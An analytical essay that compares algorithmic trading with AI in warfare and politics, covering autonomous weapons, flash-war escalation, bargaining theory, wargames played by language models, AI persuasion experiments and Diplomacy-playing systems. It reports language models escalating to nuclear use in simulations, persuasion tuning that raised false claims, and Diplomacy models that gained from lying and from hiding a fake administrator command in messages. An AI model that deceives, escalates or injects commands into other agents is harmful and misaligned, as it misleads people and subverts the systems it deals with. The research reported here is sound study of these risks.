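A more recent case is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced air force pilot five fights to none. The simulation allowed only guns and gave the program its opponent's exact position, which real sensors can't do. The program also took head-on shots that the air force forbids in training because the aircraft might collide. The contest resembled trading more than war because the program had a short list of moves, a clear score and nothing to lose in a crash.

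In September 2023, software flew a modified F-16 in a real dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots sat in the AI-controlled aircraft but did not have to take over during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. DARPA didn't announce a winner. The flights show that software can handle the manoeuvres, but people had chosen the opponent and the airspace beforehand.

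In Ukraine, autonomy has spread mainly because of radio jamming. Russia's Lancet drone can reportedly choose targets by itself, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). But Scharre told Rodriguez that people still controlled most drones at the front remotely, and that the drones didn't cooperate with one another. In a common, narrower kind of autonomy, the pilot picks a target on a screen, and software steers the last stretch if jamming breaks the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed to destroy one target from about seven to between one and two.

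Both armies also get around jamming by connecting drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which keeps the pilot in control. The competition rewarded drones that worked despite jamming, and autonomy was only one way to build them.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were much broader than the threat in Iraq required. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

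Ten days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, commanders had kept launchers on standby because of the first accident. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged and about 41,000 coalition flights. The Patriots mistakenly engaged two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But there were so few real missiles that, on these figures, friendly aircraft made up nearly a fifth of the Patriots' targets.

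The Patriot missile system took only permitted actions, but it took them against the wrong targets because its designers had prepared for a war with more enemy missiles and fewer friendly aircraft. Trading programs on an exchange don't have this problem, because a sell order is the same whoever sends it. On a battlefield, a system needs both limits on its actions and a correct picture of what is in front of it.

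This difference favours systems with broader understanding. A program that had the Tornado's planned route home might not have fired. It would have needed more information, but not more weapons or wider goals. The difference also favours letting people choose when to switch on automatic modes, although the second shooting shows that people can get that wrong too.

### The argument for a flash war

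A *flash war* is a conflict that automated forces escalate faster than people can understand or stop it. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* used the term in 2015, and Scharre made the comparison with markets in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018).

1. Faster forces win battles, so each side hands more decisions to machines, as trading firms did.
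2. The two sides' machines react to one another, and nobody can test them together beforehand because each side keeps its own secret.
3. Some of these reactions feed on themselves and escalate the fighting in ways that neither side planned.
4. Markets have circuit breakers, but no authority can halt a war.

Defense One illustrates the third step with two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon in 2011. One program always set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's, so each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268. A textbook on fly genetics ended up at $23.6 million, which would take about 52 rounds from a starting price of $100. Both programs were working correctly, but neither seller wanted that price.

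The booksellers' programs could escalate because each could set any price. A missile defence that can only shoot at incoming objects cannot escalate this way. Two such defences facing each other across a border would not fire until somebody launched something. A flash war requires machines that are permitted to strike back at more than what just attacked them. Governments decide whether to give that permission, so the first step is less certain than it looks. They might give it to keep up with faster rivals. Scharre recalled to Rodriguez that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, had asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

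### Whether anyone could stop it

Market halts depend on five conditions. Only one of them, that an authority can identify the participants, partly holds in war. Radar and satellites can often trace a missile to the country that launched it, but they can't show whether anyone meant to launch it, so here too people have reason to investigate before retaliating.

No operator controls access to a war, so the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty instead. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on such things as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If it rose too quickly, all sides' AI systems would pause or reduce their attacks while their sensors kept working. The essay cites the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. That body's inspectors can visit factories and count destroyed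 shells, but a software pause would be harder to verify because an army could delete it soon after an inspection.

The essay also concedes that a circuit breaker might favour an aggressor who achieves his aims without triggering it. Triggering it could also help him, because a halt in combat, like a halt in trading, would leave each side with what it held at that moment, including any island the aggressor had just taken.

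A simple model shows why pausing alone is dangerous. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War what happens when every surviving unit destroys enemies at a constant rate. Give two sides 1,000 drones each, and let 1,000 drones destroy 100 enemy drones a minute. If side A holds its fire for five minutes while its commanders find out what is happening, it loses 500 drones and side B loses none. In Lanchester's model, the difference between the squares of the two numbers then stays constant for the rest of the battle. B's remaining force when A has none left is therefore

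√(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 drones.

If A hesitates for five minutes, an even battle becomes a rout. If both sides had paused, neither would have lost anything. The model exaggerates the danger by assuming that A's drones sit idle as targets. A commander can also stop attacking and keep defending, an option that a trader in a halted market doesn't have.

Nobody can undo a sinking or a death, which favours leaving decisions to humans unless the enemy's first strike would destroy the means to retaliate. The Soviet Union feared such a strike during the Cold War and built a system called Perimeter in response. By most accounts, it could pass the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker if an attack had cut off the leadership, so even this system left the decision to people.

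### Why a state cannot simply leave

A trader who dislikes the odds can sell his holdings and keep the remaining cash. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps explain why a state may not have that choice, even when fighting will leave both sides worse off.

Two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A would win a war with a probability of 60 per cent, and the war would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. In general, if the territory is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both sides prefer a share *x* for A whenever

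*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

War destroys lives and resources, so there is always a range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon therefore asks what could stop rational leaders from reaching one of these deals or keeping to it.

One obstacle is private information. If A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it will demand at least 60. If B puts A's chance at only 40 per cent, it will offer at most 50. They could compare evidence, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and a state that reveals how a weapon works helps its enemy counter that weapon. Scharre made a similar point to Rodriguez about AI. A government can count its rival's tanks and aircraft, but it has no good way to tell whose software for controlling drone swarms is better without fighting.

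The other main obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each side can then expect 60 from striking first, after subtracting the 10 it loses in the fighting. Each would need at least 60 to be content with waiting, but there is only 100 to divide. Both would sign a promise not to attack if someone could enforce it, but nobody can. With these losses, the problem appears once the first attacker's chance of winning rises above 60 per cent. A state that expects to fall far behind its rival has a related problem, because the rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

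In a market, the clearing house makes promises reliable and the law protects whatever a losing trader has left. A state that stops competing has to trust its rival to keep its promises and to leave alone what the state still has. This increases the pressure to rely on AI systems of doubtful reliability, but it also makes promises more valuable when they come from people whom the other side can hold responsible.

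It is an open question whether AI will improve the first attacker's chance of success. Fast, coordinated attacks could improve it, but Scharre pointed out that drones make surprise harder, since each army in Ukraine can see the other gathering troops for an assault.

### Leaders set much of the pace

The best objection to the flash-war argument is that political leaders, rather than weapons, decide how to respond to a battle, so a missile or a lost aircraft does not automatically lead to war. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. In November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border, and Russia responded mainly with economic sanctions.

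Armies also need fuel and ammunition, and software cannot move a tank division across a border in milliseconds. Scharre himself expects the shift to machine-speed war to take decades, and he told Rodriguez that American officers strongly prefer to keep people in control.

But leaders in both cases had days to consider a single incident. After a thousand exchanges of fire in an hour, they would face a different decision, probably with many people already dead. Human judgement under time pressure has a mixed record. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning of five American nuclear missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he disobeyed orders by not passing the warning on. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, who also had minutes to decide, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. Iran did not go to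 war over it, which again supports the objection.

With today's forces, a full-scale war therefore seems unlikely to start and spread without any political decision. It is easier to imagine a short battle that leaders can't stop and whose result they have to accept. Armed forces also have fewer reasons to limit automation at sea or in the air, where there are few civilians and machines are easier to tell apart.

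### Substitutes for a halt

Governments have no authority above them, but they have tried for decades to slow crises down. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and decode. The two governments opened a direct teletype link the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were going to investigate.

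A hotline can therefore provide an explanation of intent, which radar can't, but it only works if people use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. India took two days to explain its stray missile to Pakistan.

Another approach is to agree on conduct in advance. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet ships had to signal certain manoeuvres and could not simulate attacks on each other. In 2021, Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft. Such rules are less useful once fighting starts, but they avoid the main weakness of a treaty-based circuit breaker, because a captain does not need to read an unmanned boat's code to see whether it keeps its distance.

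*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an American-Chinese accord of November 2024 as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The published statement was narrower, and affirmed only the need for human control over the decision to use the weapons. It doesn't rule out using AI for the warnings and advice that a president receives before deciding. Outsiders can't verify such promises, but leaders have their own reasons to keep them, since few would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without their approval.

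The newest substitute is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. The White House and China's State Council described it in nearly the same words, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the State Council wrote "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 12 November the two governments were still developing it (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said it would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

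The specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers, or an accidental attack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, one of the specialists, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for passing reports on. Suspicion is another obstacle. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in 2024, the Chinese side called the danger academic and turned to export controls, the Los Angeles Times reported. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials tended to regard any American proposal for limits as a trap.

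If the channel works, it could stop a government from mistaking a rogue agent for an attack. It can't pause anyone's systems, and officials can't write, translate and read a message in time to influence a five-minute battle. Hotlines and incident agreements are most useful between battles, when leaders decide whether to fight another.

### Language models in simulated wars

Nobody has put a language model in charge of a real crisis, so the evidence on how one would behave comes from games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), eight copies of the same model each ran an invented nation for 14 turns. Every turn, each copy could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times in each of three opening situations, and scored every action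 from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in escalation later. They also built up their armed forces, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive of the four models with safety training. In the neutral situation, its average escalation score rose from 10 to 26, and it used nuclear weapons in about 0.2 per cent of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

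These models are obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues gave some nations conflicting goals that made trouble likely. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The same figure also appears for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or signals, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear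 signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in that sense. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of those cases came from a game feature that randomly escalated some actions to imitate accidents.

No model chose any of the eight options for giving something up. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight.

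Payne's rules explain part of this. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. This scoring gave models a reason to refuse concessions. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. Twenty-one games are too few for precise percentages.

Jensen and colleagues tested models without an opponent or a score. They asked eight models 9,514 multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each, and varied which country had to act. In the crisis questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but threatened to use them in between 8 and 22 per cent.

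| Experiment | Form | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight nations, 14 turns | At most about 0.2 per cent of actions by safety-trained models |
| Payne | Two rivals, up to 40 turns, territory as the score | By at least one side in 95 per cent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions, no opponent | Under 2 per cent of answers in crisis questions |

The three measures aren't directly comparable, since a longer game gives a model more chances to use a weapon at least once. Still, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two newer experiments. The set-up seems to matter at least as much as the model, much as a market's rules determine what its traders learn to do.

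The answers were also unstable. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions, 14 of 24 answers about arms control did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, a preference that the fixed list had hidden.

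Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with human players, so none of this shows that people would do better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulated crises. The models chose much as people did in the first round and then diverged, and they mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. This is a milder picture than Payne's, which is another reason not to treat any single game as a forecast.

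### Can strategy stay with people?

Drexler argued that competition pushes armies to automate tactical decisions but puts little pressure on them to hand over strategic ones. Events so far fit his argument. Machines shoot down missiles and steer drones, but no government is known to have let one choose its war aims. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He was more concerned about AI systems that advise the people who control the missiles.

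AI advice can also put human control at risk, though less obviously. In an essay on flash wars from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an AI system warns a commander that Russian tanks are crossing into NATO territory, and he has minutes to choose from the responses it suggests. He makes the decision, but he can't check the warning or think of another response. If the system would have suggested something different a moment later, as the models in Jensen and colleagues' experiment often did, his choice also depends on chance without his knowing it.

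Such advisers are also hard to test. A trading firm can try a program on thousands of past days, but there has never been a surprise nuclear attack to train or test a warning system on. In the 1980s the Soviet Union fed a computer possible signs of an American attack, such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre told Rodriguez that Soviet agents were judged by how much they reported, so they sent worthless data. These problems are a good argument for Drexler's position that people should keep strategic judgement, though they may not.

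A harder problem for Drexler is that fast tactics can settle a strategic question before anyone has considered it. If a ten-minute battle destroys a fleet, the president still sets strategy but can no longer choose one that needs the fleet. Knight Capital's managers likewise kept full authority over the firm's strategy while its faulty software ran up losses. Drexler answers that people can decide in advance what the fast systems may do. That works in missile defence, where the order is simple and the threat is usually clear. It works less well when the plan's assumptions fail, as the Patriot's did, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make them fail.

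So the separation between tactics and strategy is more likely to break down in war than in trading, where a firm can lose no more than its capital and an exchange can halt the market. It also depends on how long governments can safely wait before acting, which they can influence. A country whose nuclear missiles are on submarines can retaliate after a first strike, so its president doesn't have to act on a warning within minutes. Dispersed aircraft and spare communication links also give leaders more time in a conventional war. They lower the first attacker's chance of winning, which also makes Fearon's bargains easier to keep.

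Submarines that can survive a first strike give leaders time to decide whether to retaliate, but they are expensive. A small country without them, next to a much stronger one, may have only a few minutes between the first warning and the loss of its air force. Its leaders have the strongest reason to let machines retaliate without human approval, but they would also have the least chance of surviving a mistake.

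## Which trading lessons hold in political contests

Elections, unlike wars, share two features with markets. They follow a published calendar, and in a stable democracy the loser is unharmed and can run again. But the winner also gains influence over the rules of the next election, which a trader does not gain by making a profit.

Politics consists of many smaller contests, and some of them are much more like trading than others.

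| Task | Available moves | First clear result |
|---|---|---|
| Buying online advertisements | Audience, budget, bid and version | Within hours |
| Raising money by text message | Recipients, wording, timing and amount requested | Within about a day |
| Forming a governing coalition | Anything a possible partner might want | After weeks or months |
| Changing electoral rules | Statutes, lawsuits, referendums and appointments | Often after years |

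Suppose a campaign sends two versions of a fundraising message to 50,000 people each. One brings in 500 donations and the other 600. If the versions were equally good, the difference in donation counts would have a standard deviation of about 33, so a gap of 100 is unlikely to be luck. By the next morning the campaign knows which version to send to its other supporters. A bounded program can run such tests every day without understanding tax policy.

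Speed matters less in political contests than in high-frequency trading. An hour's delay does a fundraiser little harm, so a member of staff can read both versions of a message before they go out. But when a campaign uses a language model to hold conversations with voters, nobody can approve thousands of replies as the model writes them.

### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model. About 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

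Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The first model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Across the open models that used this method, the share of accurate claims fell by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy fell more under the information instruction, with one version of GPT-4o making accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of these methods, since ordering a model to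 invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to chat by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten policy positions and researched them in advance, and the best could win £1,000.

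| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |

Coaching let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it produced 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its speed helped because it could fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down.

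In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. But they had to work by text and could not paste in prepared answers, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat them in person.

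### From a changed mind to power

A party wants to govern, and a change in opinion is only a proxy for that. The proxy can fail at the first step, because people may agree with a cause without acting on it.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But instructing the AI to provide information about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, was the worst of eight for producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of strategies. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the signatures came mostly from people who already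 did. A campaign that trained its system to change opinions could therefore choose the wrong strategy for getting supporters to vote.

Across 15 versions of the conversation, the effect on opinion was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing. But with only 15 data points, Hackenburg and colleagues could have missed a moderate correlation.

Persuasive effects also fade. When participants in the comparison with debaters were questioned again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

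Suppose a candidate is set to lose by 6,000 votes and must win over 3,000 of her opponent's supporters. If each conversation raised the chance of switching by 12.9 percentage points, she would need about 23,000 conversations, or about 158,000 if it raised the chance by 1.9 points. Agreeing with a policy is not the same as voting for a candidate, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why timing and reach matter. The conversations in the experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid participants.

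Her opponent can use the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides have them, influence may pass to the companies that supply the models and decide which positions they can be used to argue for. An exchange would have similar power if it accepted only buy orders from one firm and only sell orders from another.

### AI personas and recent elections

An operator who can't persuade people to talk to a chatbot may disguise it as another citizen. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared aims, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little human oversight. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular, or harass a politician until she withdrew from public life.

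Schroeder and colleagues make clear that these warnings are conditional. They note that during Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They expect AI to remove some of the limits on human-run operations like this one, but they don't measure how much difference that would make.

Operators are using the tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort, which OpenAI detected, to place almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Some legitimate outlets published the material. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63 per cent of the vote. We can't tell from either case how many votes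 changed.

Before the November 2026 US midterms, Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* warned that fabricated images and voices could frighten people out of voting. Strategists and experts quoted in The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) thought the first realistic AI advertisements appeared effective.

After the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reported that the election had passed without major disruption and with no sign that vote counts had been altered. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Experts cautioned that other operations might yet be discovered.

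Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, up from about $50,000 in 2024. According to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), more than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advertisement showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he won his Senate race in Texas.

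These defeats don't prove that the advertisements failed. Democrats won by a landslide, and a candidate who would have lost by six points without the advertisements might have lost by five with them. Measuring their effect would require showing them only in randomly chosen areas. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists the technology's effectiveness among the open questions. Experiments have shown that AI can change the opinions of people who are paid to talk with it, and campaigns do use AI, but nobody has shown that it decided an election.

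### Diplomacy, or negotiation with fixed rules

Politics also depends on bargaining, which is hard to study when everything else changes at the same time. In the board game Diplomacy, the rules stay fixed. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to control a majority of the 34 supply centres. They negotiate in private, making promises they are free to break, then write down their orders and reveal them simultaneously.

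*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a system from Meta's research team that joins a language model to a planner. Cicero predicted the other players' orders from the board and the conversation. The planner then chose orders for Cicero and orders to seek from its partners, and the language model wrote messages to fit that plan. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

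Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero's strength was planning, though much of the press coverage credited its skill at negotiation. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the other player adopted an order he hadn't already planned. By that measure, 21.1 per cent of people's suggestions to other people were persuasive, compared with 10.9 per cent of Cicero's. In games among copies of Cicero, being able to talk gained a player at most about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

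Cicero won 20 of the 24 games against people. The result was less decisive than it sounds, because copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The people also knew they might be facing a machine and had only ten minutes to negotiate each turn.

An expert quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) thought that Diplodocus, Meta's system for a version of Diplomacy without talking, had raised the standard of play. That also fits the view that success came mostly from planning. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that discussing specific moves and building rapport were correlated with gaining territory among human players. The correlations were weak, at 0.24 or less, and don't show that the talking caused the gains.

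General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. The larger models generally did better. Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid. When the researchers told the small model to attack more, it went from winning three games in ten to winning nine.

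In another test, a model playing Turkey had to win over rivals who all considered it an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. Hiding a fake command from an administrator in a message succeeded about as often as the best of these tactics and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. The model playing the rivals was small and had not been warned about such commands, so the result is weak evidence about people. It would matter to a party that let an AI agent negotiate for it, because the other side could attack the agent's software instead of improving its offer.

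A Diplomacy player can write anything in a message, but the message affects the game only if it leads someone to change an order, and players choose orders from a list of possible ones. That is why a bounded system with a good planner could win without being especially persuasive.

### Coalitions, agendas and maps

Outside the game, people also bargain over things that aren't on any list. Suppose three parties hold 45, 35 and 20 seats in a parliament of 100. Any two can form a majority, so the smallest party can put either of the others in office. In return, it might ask for a ministry, a railway or an end to an investigation. One of the larger parties could instead try to split the smallest party. A program that had learned only to win votes would be of little use here.

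The order of business can matter as much as the number of seats. For example, three equal factions might be choosing between a railway, a road and a tax cut.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Railway | Road | Tax cut |
| 2 | Road | Tax cut | Railway |
| 3 | Tax cut | Railway | Road |

Of three factions in a parliament, two prefer the railway to the road, two prefer the road to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the railway. If parliament votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option, a chairman who wants the railway can schedule the vote between the road and the tax cut first. The road wins, and then loses to the railway. With a different first vote, he could get either of the other results. He doesn't have to change anyone's opinion, though this assumes that everyone votes honestly.

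Electoral maps offer a similar advantage. Suppose 30 voters support party A and 20 support party B, and a map divides them into five districts of ten. If every district has six A voters and four B voters, A wins all five seats. If a different map puts the same voters into three districts with four A voters and six B voters each, and two with nine A voters and one B voter each, B wins three seats.

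In August 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map to gain up to five seats. That November, California's voters approved a map meant to give Democrats about as many. Software is good at drawing maps, because it can generate thousands and score each one against past election results. But adopting a map took a legislature in Texas and a referendum in California, and then lawyers on both sides went to court.

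Online platforms can change their rules with less formality. Meta and X replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, The Straits Times reported. Elon Musk owned X while he spent more than $250 million to help Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. If the owner of a financial exchange traded on it at that scale, its other customers would worry.

### When the contestants appoint the regulator

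A party that wins power can appoint election officials, set their budgets and change the laws they enforce. Traders lobby their regulator, but making money doesn't give them that authority over it.

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign-finance law, has six seats and needs four votes for most important decisions. In the spring of 2025 it fell below four members, after President Trump dismissed one commissioner and others left. WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025) reported that his administration had also cut back programmes to protect elections. No federal rule limited AI in political messages before the midterms, and only about 30 states had laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that politicians may keep the rules weak because they do not want to restrict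 a tool that helps them.

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who regulates them. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president and an investment firm reportedly spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law (The Standard, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections*, 2026). But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that such funds struggled to turn their spending into victories.

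Courts, constitutions and election bodies still constrain people in power. After the 2020 presidential election, Trump and his allies lost nearly all of more than 60 lawsuits, some of them before judges he had appointed. Georgia's chief election official, a fellow Republican, refused his request to find more votes. In 2026 the president's party lost Congress even though it controlled the executive branch.

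Some courts can cancel an election result, as an exchange can cancel a trade. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The authorities later barred the first-round winner from standing in the new election of May 2025. Nobody had established how many votes the campaign had moved, and politicians appoint the court's judges, so many of his supporters saw the ruling as a political act. When an exchange cancels trades that are 60 per cent away from the normal price, the traders who lose out can check the calculation.

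These institutions are strongest when no single victory can replace everyone in them. Long, staggered terms for judges and election officials make such a replacement harder. In Hungary, the party Fidesz and its ally won 53 per cent of the vote in 2010, which gave them two-thirds of the seats and the power to adopt a new constitution and electoral law. In 2014 they kept their two-thirds majority with 45 per cent of the vote.

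As in cyber conflict, aggressive autonomous agents suit operators who are hard to identify, such as a foreign intelligence service that runs thousands of fake citizens. A domestic party can use similar agents in secret, but voters can punish it if they find out.

Trading is a good guide to how parties will buy advertisements and test messages, where narrow programs are enough and staff can still set the limits. But a party can also gain power by finding a new ally or changing the rules, so trading is a poor guide to who wins it. These moves reward broad skill, though no experiment has yet tested an autonomous agent that runs a whole campaign. People also keep a large role, because laws and coalitions still need their consent.
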